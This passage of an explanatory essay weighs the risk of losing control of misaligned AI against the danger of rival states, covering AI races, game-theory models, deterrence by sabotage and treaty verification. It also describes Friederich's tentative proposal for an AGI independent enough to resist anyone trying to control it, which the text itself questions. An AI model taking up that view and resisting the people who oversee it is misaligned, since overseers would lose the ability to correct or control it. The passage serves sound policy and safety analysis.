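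Current training techniques can also either reduce misuse or make it easier. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Harmlessness should reduce misuse, but a small amount of further training can remove it. A government that controlled the developers, or had stolen the model's weights, could do this. Researchers who developed a related method that replaces much of the human feedback with AI feedback acknowledged that their method made it "easier to train pernicious systems".

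Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine only a few techniques and call the matter "necessarily speculative". Some safety work seems less open to the objection. Research on *robustness*, for example, aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it, which should make misuse by outsiders harder.

The trade-off complicates a proposal by Rendall and colleagues, who say a country that learns how to align AI has an incentive to tell its rivals, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They cite as precedent the American decision to share information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Unlike these links, which do not make a weapon more powerful, an alignment technique could make a rival's AI more useful for conquest. Sharing the technique would look wise to a government only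 if it feared loss of control more than it feared the rival.

### Should democracies want obedient AI?

The philosopher Simon Friederich, whose 2023 argument Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss, thinks democracies should perhaps not aim for obedient AGI. He compares a political leader's obedient AGI to a police force that puts the leader's wishes above the law. Parliament could pass rules about how the leader may use it, but the AGI would not resist if the leader broke them.

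Friederich expects the danger of misalignment to be highest when AGI arrives and to fall almost to zero once people know how to align it. The danger from obedient AGI would last as long as the technology did, since a bad owner could appear at any time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a single 20% chance of losing control when AGI arrives, and afterwards a 1% chance each year that an owner uses it to seize permanent power. The second danger catches up with the first in about 22 years and is three times as large after a century:

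$$1 - 0.99^{22} \approx 20\% \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

Friederich would prefer an AGI that belonged to no one and was independent enough to resist anyone who tried to take it over. He likens it to a university with academic freedom or to a constitutional court. But people who fear misalignment are trying to prevent an AI that can refuse to obey. Such an AI would be safe only if its own goals were good, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that. Friederich offers the idea tentatively and admits that every step would be extremely hard.

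### Dangerous knowledge

Nielsen emphasizes the power of superintelligence, rather than who controls it, because he worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and easily made technologies that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows of one, and there may not be any. But useful and dangerous discoveries often come from the same science. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also to nuclear weapons. If recipes for ruin exist, AI might find one much sooner than people would, or find one that people never would.

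With AI's help, a small group could be as dangerous as a state. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons, but killed far fewer people than it intended. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

Nielsen does not think alignment will prevent this, because a well-behaved AI from one company won't stop an army or a group of enthusiasts from building one with fewer restrictions. Alignment research may also bring the danger sooner. Training with human feedback made ChatGPT much more polite than earlier chatbots, which contributed to its success and to the race that followed. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely, though he says he very much hopes he is wrong. He would rather see more work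 on institutions and defences outside the AI companies.

That judgement looks too harsh if no recipe for ruin exists, or if AI helps defenders as much as attackers, for instance by speeding up vaccine development. Companies might also have raced just as fast if their chatbots had been ruder. But if Nielsen is right about the underlying danger, ranking misaligned AI against hostile states leaves out the possibility that almost anyone could cause a catastrophe.

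### Losing power without an enemy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that requires neither a rogue AI nor an enemy. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

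If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. A government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to an oil state, which can buy the loyalty of powerful groups without needing taxes from the public.

Nobody would have to intend any of this. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster competitors, and countries that relied on people for defence might fall behind their rivals. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use some of the money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop. In the milder version, people might grow richer while losing control of their society. In the worst version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could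 no longer meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

Oil states also give some reason for hope. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People might likewise keep their power if they secured it before their labour lost its value, perhaps through a guaranteed share of AI profits. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to run the country, whereas a fully automated government would not need its citizens to run it.

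Rivalry between states would speed up gradual disempowerment, but competition between companies could cause it even in a world at peace. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list it as one of five catastrophic risks from AI, along with takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, and a series of disruptions that ends in the collapse of society. Because the five rest on different assumptions, someone who finds takeover by misaligned AI implausible has little reason to dismiss the other four. Neither gradual disempowerment nor the collapse of society fits easily into a comparison between misaligned AI and hostile states.

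### Counting catastrophes with two causes

Even without those two risks, shared causes make it hard to say how much of the danger comes from AI and how much from states. In a hypothetical set of 18 equally likely catastrophes, a misaligned AI can set off a war only between states that already distrust each other.

| Catastrophe | Number | Prevented by solving alignment | Prevented by ending rivalry |
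|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control without a race | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Loss of control caused by a race | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| War between states | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| War set off by a misaligned AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **18** | **14** | **12** |

Solving alignment prevents 14 of the 18 catastrophes, and ending rivalry prevents 12. The two totals add up to 26 because eight catastrophes need both misalignment and rivalry, so they are counted twice.

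The order also depends on how one counts the catastrophes. AI is well ahead if they are classified by how they end, with 12 losses of control against six wars. Rivalry leads by ten to eight if they are classified by how they begin, because it starts the race in six cases and causes the four ordinary wars. Most forecasts of existential risk classify catastrophes by how they end, so they don't attribute to rivalry the losses of control it brings about. Ord's estimate for great-power war is an exception, because it treats war as a risk factor.

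### When separate rankings still help

Those who defend ranking the two dangers can reply that governments still have to divide money and attention between them. An alignment researcher can't easily become an arms-control negotiator, and a minister has time for only a few priorities. The figures in the table would help with those decisions even though they add up to more than 18, because each shows what one remedy would achieve.

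In an example with 18 catastrophes, solving alignment would prevent 14 and ending rivalry would prevent 12, provided the other danger stayed roughly the same. If rivalry had already ended, solving alignment would prevent only six more, and if alignment had already been solved, ending rivalry would prevent only four more. A government therefore needs to know what others are likely to achieve, as well as how much difference its own money would make. With the other danger unchanged, a one-in-ten chance of solving alignment would prevent 1.4 catastrophes on average, while a one-in-five chance of ending rivalry would prevent 2.4.

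Separate rankings can also mislead when reducing one danger increases the other. If solving alignment prevented 14 catastrophes but enabled three conquests by states with obedient AI, the net reduction would be 11, and ending rivalry would do more good.

Despite these complications, ranking the risks can still affect policy, as Friederich's advice shows. If misalignment is the larger risk, he thinks governments should slow AI development but may not need to do much else, because companies already want to control their own products. If the larger risk is that obedient AI will concentrate power, he thinks governments should probably start regulating the companies immediately.

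Some measures reduce both risks, so a government can adopt them without deciding which is larger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest easing the AI race, requiring independent risk assessments before companies release AI, and clarifying who is liable for harm. Publishing the weights of powerful models helps independent researchers study safety and keeps AI from concentrating power in a few hands, but it also makes it harder to keep the models aligned and gives more people the chance to misuse them.

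## Does the ranking settle whether to race?

Building AGI before a rival does could protect a country from that rival, but rushing also makes it more likely that people will lose control of the AI. Which danger a government fears more doesn't settle whether it should race, because the choice also depends on how much risk racing adds and on what else the government could do.

### Racing to buy time for safety

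Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, feared both dangers and thought a fast American programme could reduce them. In his 2024 essays, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he argued that a healthy lead over China would let the United States "'cash in' parts of the lead, if necessary, to get safety right". During an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems quickly design better AI systems, a project far ahead of its rivals could slow down and put more work into alignment. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

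This argument is most persuasive if somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever the United States does. A leader can take six months to fix a flaw if it is two years ahead of its nearest rival, but not if it is only two months ahead. Speed may also reduce safety less than it appears to, because researchers need very capable systems to study and might use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, grant that slower AI progress might therefore mean slower alignment research.

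But a race shortens the time researchers have with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Suppose the last stage before superintelligence would take two years at an ordinary pace and one year in a race. A country with a six-month lead could spend all of it on safety and still have only 18 months. It would need a lead of more than a year to have more time than it would without a race. Some of the necessary work also doesn't speed up when AI development does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the examples of passing laws and reaching a political agreement that would give the loser of a race less reason to start a war.

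The leader would also have to notice the danger and then stop. Much safety research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals, which are of little use to a project that can't risk acting on a bad result. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it had broken the promise. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would be more careful, because they think the Trump administration has shown little concern about aligning superintelligence.

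China would also have to watch the American lead grow without attacking. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a nuclear-armed rival would hold back in only three situations. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be difficult for a project that needed enormous data centres and a lot of electricity. Or the rival might expect to win, which would require a race so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

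A lead long enough to use for safety work might therefore be long enough to provoke an attack. China could shrink the lead by stealing American research, and if it can't, it has a stronger reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman may overstate the danger of attack, since Chinese leaders might doubt that superintelligence is near or fear nuclear retaliation more than an American lead. A lead of a few months might also be long enough to fix a serious flaw but too short to alarm anyone.

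Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. They argue that anyone who thinks it would overpower every other military should expect a race to be very dangerous. An AI that could defeat China's military could presumably defeat America's if it escaped control. It would probably also have to improve so suddenly that rivals couldn't keep up, which would make it harder to control.

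Even if the Americans kept control of the AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. Katzke and Futerman think that this would make a successful coup far more likely, and that a project meant to defend liberal democracy could end it. Making the AI obey the constitution rather than its operators might prevent a coup, but a rushed, secret project would leave little time to work out how.

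### When is racing worth the risk?

An example with invented figures shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 1 to a country, extinction is worth 0, and living under a rival's dominance is worth *d*. Then *d* is close to 1 if foreign rule would be tolerable and close to 0 if it would be almost as bad as extinction.

If the country races, there is a risk *r* that somebody loses control of AI and everyone dies. Otherwise the country has a 60% chance of winning. If it holds back, the rival becomes dominant, apart from a 10% risk that the rival loses control. Racing is the better choice if

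$$(1-r)(0.6+0.4d) > 0.9d$$

Racing is the better choice if *r* is below about 0.44 when *d* = 0.5, but only if *r* is below about 0.16 when *d* = 0.9. Two governments with these values of *d* would agree that extinction was the worse disaster, but if racing carried a 30% risk, the first should race and the second should hold back.

The country's choice also affects which danger is larger. With *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, the expected losses, measured from the value of a safe win, are as follows.

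| Policy | Loss from extinction | Loss from the rival's dominance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Hold back | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

For a country that races, misaligned AI is more than twice as great a danger as its rival, but for one that holds back, the rival is more than four times as great a danger as misaligned AI. Racing is the better policy here, even though it makes misaligned AI the larger danger. If racing carried a 50% risk, holding back would be better, even though the rival would then be the larger danger.

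Now suppose the two countries could agree to develop AI slowly. The agreement would delay the benefits of AGI, so it is worth 0.9 if all goes well. It carries a 5% risk of extinction, so its expected value is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. For *d* = 0.5, the agreement beats racing at any level of risk, since even a perfectly safe race would be worth only 0.8. For *d* = 0.9, it beats racing once *r* exceeds about 0.11.

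The more a country fears its rival, the better the agreement looks compared with racing, because racing leaves a 40% chance of losing to that rival. Fear of China is therefore an argument for racing only if no acceptable agreement is available. In this example, the added risk from racing and the available alternatives matter as much as which disaster is worse.

The value of *d* can still determine the choice when the only options are to build or not to build. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. If it stops, it expects a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence and either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that considered loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad would go ahead. But if China were certain to keep control, and Chinese domination were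 less than half as bad as extinction, a 20% chance of domination would be better than a 10% chance of extinction, and the United States should stop.

### Models of a race

The calculation above treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a rival will respond to what the country does. Researchers study such situations with *game theory*, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

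Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them. The winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster that harms everyone.

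Here is a simple version with invented figures. The leading team's capability is 0.3 higher than the other team's, and both know it. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI would be safe. The team with the higher capability minus safety wins. If the leader chooses safety level *s* and wins, the laggard's expected value is *ds*. The laggard could instead win by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.3. It would gain by doing so if

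$$s - 0.3 > ds, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s > \frac{0.3}{1-d}$$

The leader therefore cannot raise its level of safety above 0.3/(1 − *d*) without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. If each team thinks its rival's victory would be as bad as extinction (*d* = 0), the leader's AI is 30% likely to be safe. If *d* is 0.5, the figure is 60%, and if *d* is 0.7 or more, the leader can be completely careful. Hostility makes the race more dangerous, and so does a narrow lead. With *d* at 0.5, cutting the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

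This is a problem for anyone who argues for racing because losing would be intolerable. If both sides believe that, both will take fewer precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions a less obvious result of the model, that knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to skip precautions.

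Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use simpler models, in which each of two countries either races or holds back. They begin with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assign, then change them as their argument proceeds. The table gives the payoff to one country in each situation.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
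| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubt that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, but if both race they get 2 each instead of the 3 they would get if neither did. Adding the dangers of a race lowers the 2 to 1, which makes the result worse without giving either country a reason to stop.

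Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They say this means racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

Only the last row gives a country a reason to hold back. It is a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

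$$5p > 3p + 1(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The exact threshold means little, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to matter. Their case for holding back therefore depends on the claim that mutual restraint would be better for a country than racing alone. That seems right if a lone racer would run a substantial risk of losing control or starting a war, but it may be wrong if the risks are small and the winner could dominate the world. They don't say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, though under the payoffs in their final table it should race too.

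Katzke and Futerman also describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to cooperate. The threshold is low because mutual cooperation is worth so much more than a mutual race.

RAND, an American research organisation, published another model, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon. Despite its title, the paper combines the prisoner's dilemma with the trust dilemma, according to Roussel and colleagues. It accounts for the returns countries earn on their investment before they reach AGI, and for their beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. Early returns matter because a country that profits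 from each improvement has a reason to continue even if it fears the final step to AGI.

### Could a pause serve a country's own interests?

Roussel and colleagues ask when two self-interested countries would pause the development of superintelligence. A *frontrunner* and a *laggard* each choose to race or pause, and the result depends on four things:

- The capability gap between the two countries.
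- The winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 (winning brings no special benefit) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*. When it is small, the more capable country almost always wins.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. A country that races and wins has an 85% chance, *s*, of keeping control of its AI. A country that pauses takes no risk but is more likely to lose to one that races. If the other country pauses, pausing is the better response when

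$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q - 1$$

where *q* is the chance that the other country would win if both paused. For two evenly matched countries, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. In other words, the catastrophe must be below defeat by at least 1.6 times as much as defeat is below victory. On the scale from extinction to victory used in the racing example above, this corresponds to *d* of about 0.62.

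A similar formula gives the cost at which a country should pause even if its rival is racing. These thresholds produce four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call strategic worlds. Their formulas give the following values of *C*, again with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1.

| Strategic world | Evenly matched countries | Frontrunner has an 88% chance if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| *Preemption*: both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
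| *Subversion*: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| *Trust*: both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| *Safe Harmony*: both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

These figures give Aschenbrenner some support, because a country with a comfortable lead has reason to pause at a lower cost of catastrophe than one with an equal rival. But at costs between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard would use the pause to try to overtake the leader. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes restraint more attractive. Either reducing *W* to 0.7 or doubling *σ* lowers the cost at which evenly matched countries would hold back from 1.6 to about 0.8.

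The 15% risk from racing is the weakest of the model's inputs. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers but don't show how they got 15% from the results. The median researcher gave about a 5% chance of extinction, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and an earlier group gave a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad one. The survey questions were also about AI in general, not how much risk a race between countries would add. If the risk were 5%, the threshold of 1.6 would rise to about 2.9.

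The model also makes pausing look better than it might be. It assumes that when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence and is certain to keep control of it. A real moratorium might leave the technical problems unsolved, or delay great benefits for decades. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: the countries choose only once, and have no elections or competing interest groups.

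They argue that a stable pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly recognise how bad losing control of AI would be. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show what value of *C* any government would accept. Most of the official actions they cite also date from 2023 and 2024, before President Trump returned to office.

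### Is China racing?

In a trust dilemma, a country's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI between states had begun. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, and researchers were still moving between countries. Many companies were also publishing the weights of leading models, which a government determined to win would probably have prevented.

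Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and resources suggested it was racing to AGI. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least in public. They noted that neither country had imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Even the United States had repeatedly loosened its chip export restrictions, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

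There is evidence on the other side. Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this when it argued that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". One company's plan doesn't show that the government is racing, but the Chinese state would presumably have access to the results if Alibaba succeeded.

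Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a race. Companies in both countries can prioritize being first over caution even if their governments do not. Hendrycks and colleagues say that large corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". A race between companies could still end in a loss of control, but it is weaker evidence that China is seeking world domination.

A secret Chinese project is possible, but Katzke and Futerman think a serious attempt to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide because of the large data centres it would need. If so, the absence of a visible government project is reasonably good evidence that no secret one exists. That evidence weakens as researchers find ways to train powerful AI with less hardware or to spread the work over many sites.

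Americans have misjudged such races before. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped launch the Manhattan Project, but German officials decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort to build one. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, fewer than the United States. Rendall and colleagues compare today's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

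Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, with the help of secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project. The following month, the CIA still thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953.

A false belief that China is racing would be particularly harmful if it made China race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an American race would persuade Chinese leaders that they needed AGI to protect themselves, and might convince them that mutual restraint was impossible. In their final table, both countries' payoffs would then fall from 5 to 1. Failing to notice a real Chinese race could leave the United States with 0, when racing too would have given it 1. The United States ends up worse off after the second mistake, but it loses more from the first, 4 points rather than 1.

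### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject both racing and a voluntary pause. They think a pause would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking. They think an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would fail because China would see it from space and try to stop it. They add that many of the best researchers it would need are Chinese nationals.

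They propose deterrence instead, under the name *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence, so none would expect its own project to succeed. The idea is based on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

The sabotage would begin covertly, with spies watching a rival's project. Insiders or hackers might then damage its training so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling systems or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes would probably be unnecessary, because defence is so difficult. Putting a large data centre underground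 could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total.

A government can find sabotage attractive without ranking the two dangers. A rival that builds superintelligence may dominate the world if it keeps control of it, and everyone may die if it loses control. Sabotage would prevent both outcomes. It would also threaten a careful project as much as a careless one, unless the saboteur could tell them apart and cared about the difference.

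Other writers doubt that sabotage would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their response, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that countries with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, even in wartime. AI might also help a project find and repair weaknesses in its own software. If cyberattacks stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that threat might not be credible against a nuclear power.

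Deterrence also requires both sides to already find the threat credible. A government that doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous or decisive won't expect anyone to risk a war over it, so it may ignore the threat until an attack comes. Nuclear deterrence has an advantage here, because everyone knows what a nuclear weapon can do. A government might also attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system in a particular building.

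Even successful deterrence would probably be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let countries train the same systems in smaller data centres that were harder to find. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that rivals would train their AIs to prevail over powerful enemies, which might make the AIs more likely to seek power. But they don't reject deterrence outright, because a few years' delay could give people time to improve alignment and negotiate, and because a race could lead to nuclear war too. They are unsure whether deterrence would be safer than racing.

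### Could anyone verify an agreement?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a treaty would be ineffective without ways to check compliance, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Katzke and Futerman reply that verification would not have to be perfect. In a trust dilemma, a country wants to cheat only if it thinks its rival is cheating, so inspections just have to make cheating unlikely enough that neither side expects it.

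How unlikely cheating must be depends on how dangerous racing is. In the earlier example, racing has a 60% chance of victory and a rival's dominance is worth 0.5. Suppose an agreement is worth 0.855 if it holds and 0.45 if the rival cheats and becomes dominant. If racing carries a 30% risk of losing control, it is worth 0.56, and the agreement is better as long as it has at least a 27% chance of holding. If the risk is 10%, racing is worth 0.72, and the agreement needs a 67% chance. So the more dangerous a country thinks racing is, the weaker the verification it can accept.

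Inspections can also reveal too much, because inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is obeying a treaty may learn how to attack that country. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this is the main reason arms-control treaties are rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that the problem is smallest when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces.

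AI in general fails both tests, so Katzke and Futerman would not try to control all of it. They think a project to build superintelligence would pass both, because it would need the largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on its product. Satellites could detect these data centres without inspectors entering them. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring equipment built into chips could provide further checks. Countries could also keep the computers that train new AI away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors learned less about their armed forces.

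A superintelligence project may be hard to distinguish from commercial AI development. Companies already train their most advanced commercial models in large data centres, and a satellite photograph can't show whether a building is producing a better office assistant or something far more capable. Inspectors would need to know what was running inside. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could eventually help by examining a project's code and reporting only whether the project obeyed the rules, though they call this speculative. Such a report would also avoid the problem in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where knowing exactly how close a rival is can make a race more dangerous.

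Verification may get harder with time for the same reason that sabotage may. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement that relied on counting large data centres might then last only a few years. They think joint safety research might succeed even if limits on AI did not, since it would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

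Someone would also have to respond to cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit there are few concrete proposals. Yudkowsky would go as far as airstrikes. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of a renewed race might be enough to deter countries from cheating once their leaders understood it.

That hope depends on the leaders agreeing about the danger. Suppose two governments both value a rival's dominance at 0.9, but one thinks racing carries a 30% risk of losing control and the other thinks the risk is 2%. On the earlier figures, racing is worth about 0.67 to the first government and 0.94 to the second, while an agreement is worth 0.855 to both. The second government would want to race even if it were certain the first would keep its word. Inspectors could catch it cheating, but it would still have a reason to cheat unless the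 first government persuaded it that the risk was higher or made the consequences of cheating worse.
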